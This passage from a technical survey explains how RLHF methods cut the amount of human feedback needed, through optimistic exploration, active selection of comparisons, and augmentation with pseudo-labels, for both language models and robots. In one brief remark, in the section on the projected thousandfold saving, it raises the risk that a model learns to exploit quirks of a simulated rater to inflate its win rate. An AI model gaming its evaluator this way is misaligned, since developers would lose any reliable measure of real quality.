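Their remedy, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

Each $\tilde y_i$ is a response from the starting model to prompt $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Lowering the loss makes these ordinary responses less likely, which leaves more probability for unusual ones.

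This is a form of optimism because of the link between probability and reward in DPO:

$$r(x,y)=\eta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}+V(x).$$

$V(x)$ is the best value the model can achieve on the prompt after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the reference model. If the reward of an ordinary response stays the same while its probability falls, $V(x)$ must rise. The model therefore behaves as if some other responses were better. The DPO loss still pushes the model to fit the comparisons, which limits this effect.

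Xie and colleagues prove that the best model found in $T$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to

$$e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out some smaller factors. Here $R$ is the range of possible rewards, $C$ is the coverability and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the algorithm can choose from. The bound depends on coverability rather than on how well the starting model covers good responses, so XPO can find responses that the starting model almost never gives. The proof requires each action to have a predictable result, which is true of adding a word to a text but often not of moving a robot.

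### Why large reward gaps are almost invisible

The factor $e^{2R}$ can make the bound useless. To cancel it, $T$ has to grow by a factor of $e^{4R}$, which is about $2\times10^{17}$ for a reward range of 10.

The reason is that the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out at large reward gaps. If one response is 10 points better than another, the worse one wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. At a gap of 11 points, it wins about once in 60,000. Someone who collects 1,000 comparisons will probably never see the worse response win in either case.

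The table shows how many comparisons it takes for the effect of one extra point to equal the typical random error in the observed win rate. The last column assumes that one answer in ten is a coin toss, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017.

| Reward gap | Worse option wins once in | Comparisons to notice one extra point | The same, with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 52 | 120 |
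| 5 | 149 | 373 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 55,000 | 71 million |

The early proofs first bound the error in the predicted preference probabilities, then convert it into an error in reward by dividing by the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which maps the reward gap between two options to a preference probability. An error of 0.0001 in the probability corresponds to a reward error of 0.0004 points at a gap of 0, but about 2 points at a gap of 10. Xie and colleagues regarded this exponential growth as an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model.

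### Choosing a better opponent

An agent only has to find the best response, which it can do by comparing good responses with each other. It doesn't need to know exactly how much better a good response is than a terrible one. If two responses have rewards of 10 and 11, each beats a response with reward 0 almost every time, but in a direct comparison the better one wins 73% of the time.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into an algorithm called SE-POPO. It trains a model against a fixed opponent, initially the starting model. After a set number of rounds, the trained model becomes the new opponent and training begins again.

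Suppose the opponent is far worse than the best possible model. The best model would beat it nearly every time, so after enough comparisons the algorithm finds a model that wins, say, 90% of the time. On a single pair of responses, a 90% win probability corresponds to a reward lead of 2.2 points. The opponent therefore improves by a roughly constant amount at each stage, and about $R$ stages bring it close to the best. Chen and colleagues prove that once a response is at most one point better than the opponent's, its reward is below the best by at most $20R$ times the difference between its win probability and that of the best response, which removes the exponential factor.

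SE-POPO also changes the bonus, which depends on the probability of beating the opponent instead of on the reward. Raising a reward estimate from 10 to 20 points hardly changes that probability, so such extreme optimism adds almost nothing to the bonus. The required number of comparisons grows with $R^7$. For a range of 10, $R^7$ is still ten million, before the other factors, but this is far below $e^{4R}$.

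Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that the exponential factor was not just a result of loose proofs. They ask whether the comparisons reduce the same uncertainty that determines the bonus. In their first example, response A is worth 1, and responses B and C are worth 0. The VPO algorithm is optimistic about how much better each response is than a fixed reference policy, which here mostly chooses A, but it draws both responses in each query from its current policy.

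If the first query leaves out A, the data contain no information about A. The most favourable reward then puts B and C far above A, so the policy almost never chooses A. The next queries compare B with C and again provide no information about A. For a reward range of 1 and $\eta=0.1$, there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for 11,000 rounds, with a loss of at least half a point in each round after the first.

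XPO avoids this trap by always drawing one response from the starting model, but that response may be too poor for the comparison to be informative. In the second example, the starting model nearly always gives a response worth 0 and rarely gives two others, worth $R$ and $R-2$. Both rare responses beat the usual one almost every time, so these comparisons do not show which of the two is better. Li and Yan prove that this can also last for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $R$, although the loss they guarantee is only 0.01 per round, with probability at least 1/64.

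The paper's own algorithm compares the current policy with the previous one and also measures optimism relative to that previous policy. Its regret bound grows as $T^{(\eta+1)/(\eta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt T$ for small $\eta$, and no other factor in the bound is exponential. But the proof covers only a fixed list of responses without prompts, and the bound grows with the square of the number of responses, which is $10^{500}$ for texts of 100 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000.

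A test by Chen and colleagues agrees with the theory about weak opponents. They trained one model on pairs of its own recent responses and another on pairs that each included a response from the starting model. The second model learned to beat this weak opponent and then largely stopped improving. After three rounds, both models beat the starting model about equally often, 91% and 89% of the time, but their average rewards were −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table has the two rewards the other way round, but its text and main results imply this order.)

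### A bonus that depends on past comparisons

The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO do not record which kinds of response the person has already compared. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add such a record in a method called DEPO. It represents each pair by the difference $\psi$ between the language model's internal features for the two responses. The uncertainty about a new pair is proportional to

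$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi},\qquad V=\lambda I+\sum_s\psi_s\psi_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over past comparisons and $\lambda$ is now a small positive constant. With $\lambda=1$, 99 comparisons that differ by one unit in the same direction reduce the uncertainty in that direction from 1 to 0.1. It stays at 1 in directions at right angles to it. DEPO adds the uncertainty to the estimated reward gap, so an unfamiliar response looks more likely to win.

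Zhang and colleagues prove that regret, measured in win probability, has an exploration term proportional to $d\sqrt T$ in the worst case. If the comparisons vary by at least $\gamma$ in every direction on average, the main part of this term becomes $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is at best equal to the worst-case term, although they present it as an improvement. Their features have a length of at most 1, so the variation averaged over $d$ directions, and therefore $\gamma$, cannot exceed $1/d$. Both versions also grow exponentially with the reward scale.

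In the experiments, the researchers scaled the uncertainty to a typical size of 0.02 points. Adding 0.02 to the gap changes the strength of the bonus's training signal for a pair by at most 2%. DEPO did slightly better than the other methods. For example, its win rate on one set of prompts was 92.8%, against 92.4% for Chen and colleagues' method, and it scored 62.5% on easy programming problems, against at most 58.4% for the others. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to explain the larger of these differences.

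### Where theory and practice part

XPO's bound depends on the number of candidate models only through its logarithm, $\ln|\Pi|$, but even that is huge for a neural network. If the candidates are all the possible settings of eight billion 16-bit weights, about the size of the models used in these experiments, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 90 billion. The bound would therefore require at least tens of billions of comparisons. Linear classes require far fewer, but someone has to know the right features in advance.

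The theorems also assume that the algorithm finds the exact optimum of its training objective after every round. XPO's objective can have many local optima, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimise as $\eta$ approaches zero, which is where exploration matters most. The experiments with SE-POPO and DEPO updated the model in three large rounds instead of after each answer. Chen and colleagues also dropped half of their bonus because it required the model to write new responses throughout training. They prove that the simplified bonus keeps nearly the same guarantee if $\eta$ is small enough. The simplified bonus tends to favour longer responses, and the final model's responses were 4% longer than those from online DPO.

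In these language-model experiments, a reward model or a set of program tests answered the comparisons, so the preferences behind the answers stayed fixed. When people answer, the assumed class of reward functions may not include one that matches what they want. The argument for optimism then fails, because more answers may not rule out a reward function that is too favourable. People can also change their minds. To keep regret low, an agent has to explore less and less as answers accumulate, so it may never collect the comparisons that would reveal the change.

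## How much human feedback do these methods save in language models?

A robot has to perform a behaviour before anyone can compare it with another, so exploring and choosing queries are separate steps. For a language model, they are nearly the same step. The model uses some computing to write many responses to one prompt, and an algorithm then picks two to show a person. This choice determines both which responses the learner tries out and which question the person answers. The algorithm can only pick from what the model writes, so methods such as XPO change the model itself to make it write less familiar responses.

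### Picking two responses out of a hundred

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) tested this choice in a simple setting, training only a reward model and leaving the language model, Google's small Gemini Nano, unchanged. For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, and a rule picked two for a simulated rater to compare. The rater was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. To test the trained reward model, they had it pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt and measured how often the rater preferred that response to an ordinary one.

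They compared four rules:

- Passive exploration shows two random responses.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high predicted reward, according to a single reward network.
- Infomax trains ten reward networks and shows the pair on which their predicted preferences vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one of the ten networks at random and takes its highest-rated response, then draws again until it gets a different one.

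Double Thompson sampling, a form of posterior sampling, did best. It needed about a tenth as many queries to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule that used only one network, but it fell well short. The ensemble of ten networks predicted individual answers about as well as the single network, so its advantage came from its uncertainty estimates and not from greater accuracy. For one prompt, the rater preferred one response 57.5% of the time, but the single network converged on the other. The ensemble also favored the wrong response at times, but its estimates remained uncertain and it ended up favoring the right one.

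Infomax learned quickly at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suspect that it kept collecting information that could not help it find the best response. For example, the most uncertain comparison can be between two mediocre responses, even though neither would ever be the best of 100.

### Four ways to use the same answers

In this experiment the language model never learned anything. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study by several of the same researchers, trained the language model as well. They started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters that had learned from example answers but not from comparisons. They used 200,000 different training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had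 learned from real human choices, answered in place of people. The study compares four algorithms:

| Algorithm | When the models learn | Which two responses the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the answers | Two random ones from the starting model |
| Periodic | From scratch after every 25,600 answers | Two random ones from the latest model |
| Online | A little after every 64 answers | Two random ones out of 16 from the current model |
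| Information-directed exploration | A little after every 64 answers | The pair out of 16 with the most uncertain preference |

All four use a separate reward model and train the language model with nearly the same rule. Given two responses $y$ and $y'$, the reward model predicts the probability $p$ that a person would prefer $y$. Training makes the language model more likely to produce $y$ if $p$ is above one half and less likely if it is below. A penalty keeps the language model close to a running average of its recent versions.

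The reward model can also score pairs that the rater never saw. For every 64 answers, the online algorithms train the language model on 512 ordered pairs from 128 prompts, and about three quarters of these pairs have no label. Most of them compare the response with the highest predicted reward to the one with the lowest. A better reward model therefore improves training well beyond the labelled pairs.

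Online training had a serious defect: performance rose for a while and then collapsed. The researchers could avoid this by lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model, but both gave worse results. Their solution, which they call an "affirmative nudge", adds a small positive number $\epsilon$ to every training signal:

$$\left(p-\tfrac12+\epsilon\right)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

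Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred to B. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. With $\epsilon=0.05$ they become +0.25 and −0.15, so the model learns slightly more from A than from B. Asghari and colleagues show that this prevents the collapse but do not explain why. It possibly helps because a negative signal makes a response less likely without specifying what should replace it, so some of the probability may go to worse text.

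### A hundred reward heads

The fourth algorithm chooses informative pairs by estimating how uncertain its reward model is. It does this with an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an extra input called an index. Each index value gives a different plausible reward function, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty. The simplest example is an ordinary ensemble, where the index selects which network to use.

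One large network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and 100 small networks, called *heads*, each turn that list into a reward. Together the heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters, whereas training 100 separate nine-billion-parameter networks would take far too much computation. Another head, which has no index, provides the single best reward estimate, used to train the language model.

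Heads that learn from the same answers may come to agree even about responses unlike any in the data. *Randomised prior functions* counter this by giving each head two parts:

$$r_k(x,y)=f_k(x,y)+p_k(x,y).$$

Both parts start with random weights, but only $f_k$ learns. The prior network $p_k$ never changes.

Suppose the answers show that one response is 0.5 points better than another, while the prior networks of two heads put the difference at 1 and −1. The trainable parts learn to add −0.5 and 1.5, so both heads output 0.5 and predict a 62% chance that the first response is preferred. For an unfamiliar pair, the prior networks might give −2 and 1. If the trainable parts have learned nothing relevant and add about zero, the heads predict 12% and 73%. These predictions differ because no answer has yet corrected for the prior networks' random outputs.

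For each prompt, the program considers all 120 pairs of 16 responses and shows the rater the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference. Christiano and colleagues used the same kind of ensemble disagreement in 2017, but the variance is much steadier with 100 heads than with their three networks. All the responses come from the current model, so none of the queries concern behaviour it no longer produces.

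In one example, the prompt asks whether a passage about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet been trained on any answers, but the variance was still lower for a difference in wording than for a difference in meaning, presumably because the pretrained network produces similar numbers for responses that mean the same thing.

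### How much of the saving comes from exploration?

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's.

This tenfold saving comes from online training and exploration together. Online training helps because the rater compares responses from an improving model instead of always from the starting model. The last two algorithms both write 16 responses and learn after every 64 answers, so the difference between them shows how much exploration contributes. The exploring algorithm also has a larger reward head, but the researchers found that a larger head did not help the others. According to the newsletter *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*,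 plain online and periodic training both beat offline training, but neither matched the exploring algorithm. Exploration by itself therefore reduced the number of answers needed, but by less than a factor of ten. Developers who already collect comparisons in rounds from their latest model would also save less than that.

The advantage of online training depended on having a reward model. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model directly from the answers, online training did only somewhat better than offline training.

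The study chooses pairs by variance, even though this infomax rule performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. None of the four algorithms uses double Thompson sampling, so it might save even more feedback. But variance may be less wasteful here, because a model that keeps improving writes fewer obviously poor responses.

### The projected thousandfold saving

The paper also predicts that one million answers with exploration would match one billion with offline training. Nobody ran an experiment of that size. The researchers fitted the curve

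$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each algorithm, where $n$ is the number of answers and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. A larger $b$ means that the win rate approaches 100% faster.

Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of $n$ that depends on the ratio of the two values of $b$. A saving of 10 at 20,000 answers and 1,000 at a million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million answers would be about 230. A modest error in the slope of either curve can therefore change the prediction several-fold. The prediction also assumes that the offline curve holds for 5,000 times as many answers as anyone collected.

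The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiments, every curve appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited size. The saving shrinks if the exploring algorithm levels off first. If offline training levels off first, no number of offline answers will match exploration, so the ratio becomes meaningless.

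Even the measured tenfold saving depends on one simulated rater, which both answered the queries and judged the results. If the language model learned to exploit a quirk of that rater, its win rate would rise even if its responses were no better.

### Choosing comparisons for direct preference optimisation

Much of the other research uses DPO, where the rewards implied by the language model's own probabilities can help decide which pairs to label.

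In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) choose the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, on which the model is most confident. They argue that a confident prediction that proves wrong produces the largest correction in training. Most query selection does the opposite. A second version first selects the prompts for which the model's responses are most varied, measured by entropy. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over nine runs, for language models with about 800 million parameters. The win rates are against the untrained model for film reviews and against a human-written summary for Reddit posts.

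| Task | Labels | Random | Largest difference | Largest difference, varied prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

On film reviews, the second version did about as well with 512 labels as random selection did with 768, a third fewer labels. Selecting prompts by entropy alone was hardly better than selecting them at random.

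Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, ask for a label when the predicted difference is *small*. (One formula in the paper reverses this rule, but the text and results imply this version.) When the difference is large, the model trains on its own prediction as if it were a human label. With 32,000 labels, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0 on six standard benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with all 62,000.

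This saving came from using the model's own confident predictions as training labels, not from choosing the queries. When Ji and colleagues dropped those labels, the model averaged at most 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 human labels, slightly less than ordinary DPO with about 36,000. The improvement over full DPO came mostly from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the average over the other five benchmarks fell.

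### Choosing the prompt

An algorithm can also choose which prompts to ask about. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* that choosing prompts at random can leave a large error. In their example, all but one of $N$ prompts test the same feature of a response, and the last prompt depends on a second feature too. A learner with far fewer than $N$ labels will probably never see the last prompt, so it gives all the weight to the first feature and picks the wrong response to that prompt.

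The proof measures the loss on the worst prompt. With 10,000 prompts and 500 random labels, there is at least a 90% chance of losing 9.2 points of reward on the unusual prompt, but the average loss is only 0.0009 points per prompt. The example matters if the unusual prompt is about, say, a medical emergency, but it gives no reason to expect a higher average win rate.

Their algorithm, APO, chooses the prompt and pair whose features differ in the direction that past comparisons have measured worst. On film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the available comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On general dialogue with a two-billion-parameter model, APO's responses beat those from random selection 60% to 40%. But for the dialogue test, the researchers built a training set in which more than half the pairs had nearly equal rewards, to show the importance of careful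 selection. Random selection would probably do better on an ordinary dataset than it did here.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) found that choosing comparisons by uncertainty alone yields redundant ones in language models too, so its method also favors varied prompts. The method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences.

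*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) combines uncertainty and variety using the language model's gradients, which describe how its weights would have to change to raise the implied reward of a response. If the difference between two responses' gradients is unlike that of any labelled pair, a person's choice between them should teach the model something new. A full gradient has billions of numbers, so the method computes it only for a small set of added weights and compresses it to 8,192 numbers. It also scales all gradients to the same length, since it would otherwise favour short responses.

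In each round, the program chose 50 of 3,000 pairs, and a reward model trained on human preferences labelled them. ActiveDPO earned higher rewards than random choice, APO and the largest-difference rule on two tasks, with three models of two to seven billion parameters. The theory behind it applies to very wide, simple networks, and the researchers argue that it extends to language models. How good such approximations are for deep reward models is still poorly understood, according to a statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

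Lin and colleagues also found that the best data depend on the model. They trained two versions of the same model on different example answers, then gave both the same three sets of comparisons. The set that was best for one version was worst for the other. Labels chosen for one model may therefore be less useful for its successor, which would reduce the saving for developers who reuse their data.

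### Why random choice sometimes does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* tested the largest-difference rule with varied prompts on newer models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models learned by online DPO, and several reward models and versions of GPT-5 served as judges. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random choice, and each cycle of querying and training took about 20 times as long. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random choice had the higher win rate for every model.

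The selection rule did have one benefit, which was to keep the two-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on general benchmarks almost unchanged during harmlessness training. With random choice, the model sometimes collapsed, and its accuracy fell by an average of 10 to 12 points, depending on the judge. Stronger models collapsed less, so this protection mattered less for them.

This result seems to conflict with a tenfold saving because the two studies test different things. The tenfold figure comes from comparing exploration with offline training, whereas *Random Is Hard to Beat* trains online in both conditions and changes only how pairs are chosen. Both of its conditions would therefore include much of the tenfold saving.

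The selection rules also differ. A large difference in implied reward shows that the model is confident, but not that its confidence is justified. Lin and colleagues found that choosing the largest differences worked well in the first round with the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 but later did worse than random choice. They argue that the model's confident predictions are often wrong early on, so labels correct them, but are mostly right later, when labels add little. A hundred heads can show that a prediction is uncertain at any stage of training. In the 2024 comparison, the rules with a single reward network did much worse than double Thompson sampling with ten, which also supports this explanation.

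Rules that favour large differences can still be useful when the label is mainly meant to provide a clear example of a good and a bad response. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty estimates to find pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, because earlier research found that such pairs are good training material. The method needed as little as a sixth of the labels to match or beat fixed ways of building a dataset.

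The benefit of better queries also depends on how training uses the labels. In DPO, a well-chosen label affects training only through its own pair. With a separate reward model, the label also changes the scores of all the unlabelled responses the language model learns from, so the same improvement in query quality could be much more valuable.

Finally, better queries can save feedback only if the model still has much to learn from it. When *Random Is Hard to Beat* used a strong reward model as the judge, the small Qwen model won only 50% to 60% of comparisons against its starting version under either rule. Training had changed its responses little, so better queries had little learning to speed up. The paper suggests that pretrained models mostly need to adjust their style, which almost any sample of comparisons can teach. Lin and colleagues likewise note that selection methods tend to perform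 more alike with larger models and noisier data. However, Asghari and colleagues found a large benefit with a nine-billion-parameter model, which is larger than any in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, so selection can still help larger models. Neither of these two studies tried the other's selection rule, so it is unknown how much the ensemble and the separate reward model each contributed.

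## How can altered copies of a clip stretch one human label?

Suppose a person watches a robot push a drawer shut in one clip and miss it in another, and picks the first. They would almost certainly have given the same answer if both clips had started a fraction of a second later. Augmentation therefore also trains the reward model on altered copies of the pair, with the same answer as the label. Unlike query selection, which tries to get more out of the next answer, augmentation reuses answers the program already has.

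Reusing a human label for altered copies assumes *invariance*, meaning that a person who prefers A to B would also prefer the altered A to the altered B. When this is true, the copies help the reward model ignore differences that don't matter. But nobody checks the assumption for each copy, so a program can make hundreds of wrongly labeled copies from one answer.

Which alterations are safe depends on the task. Computer-vision researchers often rotate photographs, since a rotated cat is still a cat. But *rQdia* (2025) notes that rotation may not preserve the reward of an agent that has to move right. After a quarter turn, the same movement goes up or down.

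### Cropping in time

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) introduced *temporal cropping*, the best-known augmentation for preference learning. The method takes a labelled pair of 60-step clips, picks one random length between 45 and 55 steps, and cuts both clips to that length, choosing a random starting point for each separately. If the length is 50, it might keep steps 4 to 53 of clip A and steps 9 to 58 of clip B.

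Both crops must be the same length because the Bradley-Terry model compares summed rewards. If every step earned about one point, a 55-step crop would score about 10 points more than a 45-step crop, whatever the robot did.

One labelled pair has 1,441 possible crops. They add much less information than 1,441 new answers would, because they all reuse one judgement and all contain the middle 30 steps of each clip. But they make memorising harder. A network with few labels can fit an answer by giving a high reward to a handful of states that happen to appear in the preferred clip. If a crop removes those states, the prediction fails, so training favours rewards that also predict the answer from the rest of the clip.

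### Labels from the reward model itself

SURF also trains on unlabelled pairs of clips from the agent's stored experience. For each pair, the reward model predicts the probability that a person would prefer one clip to the other. If the probability for either clip is above a threshold $\tau$, SURF uses the predicted preference as a label, called a *pseudo-label*. Otherwise it leaves the pair out. Park and colleagues set the threshold at 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task, so one clip's predicted return must exceed the other's by at least 4.6 or 6.9 points.

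The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L=\ell(\hat A,\hat B,y)+\lambda\,\mathbb 1[p>\tau]\;\ell(\hat A_u,\hat B_u,\hat y),$$

averaged over many pairs. Here $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy, and $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ are crops of a labelled pair with the person's answer $y$. The second term does the same for an unlabelled pair with pseudo-label $\hat y$. The factor $\mathbb 1[p>\tau]$ is 1 if the predicted probability $p$ of that label exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. SURF sets $\lambda$ to 1 and draws four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

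A model can learn from its own predictions in SURF because SURF makes each prediction from the full clips and trains on the crops. Suppose the full clips differ by 5 points of predicted return, so the model gives one answer a probability of 99.3%. Training on the full clips with that answer would hardly change the model, because its prediction already matches that answer. But if the crops differ by only 1 point, the model gives the same answer a probability of 73% for the crops, and training raises this towards the prediction for the full clips.

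### What the two parts contribute

Park and colleagues added SURF to PEBBLE and tested it on six robot-arm tasks and three walking and running tasks, with a scripted teacher that made no errors. With a few hundred queries, SURF succeeded about 100% of the time on one arm task, compared with about 50% for PEBBLE. It beat PEBBLE on all six arm tasks, and on four of them it matched an agent trained on the true reward.

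For opening a window, SURF needed 400 queries to match the true reward, about a sixth of the 2,500 reported in PEBBLE's own paper. The two figures come from separate studies. SURF's teacher also judged 60-step clips, whereas the paper lists 50 steps for PEBBLE, so each answer in SURF covered slightly more behaviour.

Park and colleagues trained a two-legged walker with 100 queries to separate the effects of pseudo-labels and cropping. Pseudo-labels alone made PEBBLE learn much faster and reach a higher final return. Cropping alone also helped, and the combination was best. They saw the same pattern when the arm opened a window with 400 queries and used a hammer with 10,000. They think pseudo-labels help even without crops because the extra training makes the model's predictions on unlabelled pairs more confident. In a test with 50 to 400 queries, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest with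 50 and 100.

They also tried two other augmentations on the walker. Multiplying all the measurements in a clip by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 helped, but less than cropping. Adding random noise to the measurements made performance worse. Combining either with cropping was no better than cropping alone. Cropping probably works better partly because a crop contains only states that really occurred. Multiplying the height of the walker's torso by 0.8 may make an upright robot look as if it is crouching.

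The exact settings mattered little, although lowering the threshold to 0.95 hurt performance, and drawing seven unlabelled pairs for each labelled one hurt it slightly. SURF also worked from camera images. With 200 queries, it did about as well on the walker as an agent trained on the true reward.

### When a crop changes the answer

Suppose clip A earns rewards of (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) and clip B earns (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). The returns are 5 and 4, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the person picks A 73% of the time. But over the first three steps A earns 0 and B earns 3, and the person would pick B 95% of the time. If the program crops both clips to those steps and keeps the answer "A", it trains the reward model to prefer steps that earn 0 in total to steps that earn 3.

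Choosing the crops' starting points at random does not solve this. The three possible three-step crops of A have returns of 0, 0 and 5, and those of B have returns of 3, 3 and 2. Six of the nine possible pairs have the wrong label. With four-step crops, half of the pairs do.

SURF's crops are gentler because they remove at most 15 of a clip's 60 steps. If a drawer stays shut for the last 20 steps, every crop includes at least five of them. But if the drawer closes only at the final step, 90% of the crops omit that step. The walker was an easier test because walking has no single decisive moment. Even there, cropping helped slightly less when lengths could vary by 20 steps in either direction instead of 10.

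*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that Bradley-Terry reward models get worse once more than 10% of the labels are wrong. On a task where brief events decide which clip a person prefers, cropping alone could make more than 10% of the labels wrong.

If altering a clip makes its label wrong, the program can change the label to match. *ReWiND* (2025) trains a reward model on videos of successful demonstrations, which contain no failures. It therefore plays part of a video backwards and trains the model to predict falling progress during that part. The rewound video looks like a robot arm nearly reaching a drawer and then moving away, so the model learns to lower the reward when this happens.

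### When a reward model confirms its own mistakes

Incorrect pseudo-labels can reinforce the errors of the model that made them, which *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) calls *confirmation bias*. Suppose a person wants a robot to move gently, but in the few pairs they have labelled, the gentler clip happened to be faster, so the reward model has learned to reward speed. It predicts a return of 6 for a fast, rough clip and 1 for a slow, gentle one, which gives a 99.3% chance that the person prefers the rough clip. Because this passes the 0.99 threshold, the program records the wrong answer. Training then widens the gap between the predicted returns, and more pairs with the same mistake pass the threshold.

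A confidence threshold removes uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes. Query selection may also miss these mistakes, because SURF requests human labels for pairs on which its three reward models disagree, and training on pseudo-labels could lead all three to make the same wrong prediction.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, suspect that this happened when they gave SURF only ten labels and a fixed dataset. On one dataset of a hopping robot, SURF scored 9.3, while a learner that used only the labelled pairs scored 36.5. On four arm tasks, however, SURF raised average success from 31% to 51%. Their suspicion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of bad pseudo-labels from that of cropping.

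Their own method, VOTP, makes pseudo-labels by matching unlabelled clips to labelled ones, without using the reward model. A network pretrained on videos of human activities summarises each clip as a list of numbers. *Optimal transport* then matches the two whole sets so that the total difference between matched summaries is as small as possible and every clip gets an equal share of the matching. If clip A mostly matches clips that people preferred and clip B mostly matches clips they rejected, the pseudo-label favours A.

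For example, suppose we have one labelled pair, with a winner and a loser, and two unlabelled clips, A and B. If 80% of A's share goes to the winner and 20% to the loser, and the reverse is true for B, the score in favour of A is $0.8\times0.8-0.2\times0.2=0.6$, on a scale from −1 to 1. The program keeps only unlabelled pairs whose score is far enough from zero.

With ten labels, VOTP averaged 92.8 on four walking and hopping datasets and succeeded 68% of the time on the arm tasks, compared with 93.6 and 71% for the true reward. With five human answers, a real arm lifted a banana in eight of ten attempts, compared with five of ten without pseudo-labels. But VOTP makes its own invariance assumption, that people judge similar-looking clips alike. A small coffee spill could break this assumption, as it could Hindsight PRIOR's.

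Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, keep the reward model as the labeller but filter its answers more strictly. They use a dynamics model to generate new clips and three reward models to label them. A pseudo-label has to have a high average probability, and the three predictions have to be close together. They also prove a bound on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. Besides the training loss and a term for the flexibility of the network, it contains

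$$\eta\,\Omega+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of wrong pseudo-labels, $\Omega$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, going from 100 pairs to 10,000 reduces the second term from 0.41 to 0.04. But if 5% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and $\Omega$ is 3, the first term is 0.15, and adding more pairs of the same quality doesn't reduce it. Stricter filtering lowers $\eta$, though it also leaves fewer and less varied pairs.

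Researchers use pseudo-labels for language models too. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) trains a reward model on human answers, has it label further pairs of responses, keeps the confident labels and repeats. Later methods try to stop early mistakes from persisting. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) relies mainly on human labels at first and adjusts its threshold as the model's scores change. *PerSPL* (2026) replaces all pseudo-labels after each round, restarts the reward model from random weights, and uses only human labels to judge how far to trust its predictions. Restarting removes what the network memorised, but the new model still learns from the old one's labels, so a confident mistake can survive.

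### Blurring parts of an image

A reward model that works from images can fit a few human answers by using irrelevant details, such as a shadow that appeared only in preferred clips. *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) alters the images to prevent this. It assumes the important parts of an image are the ones that move.

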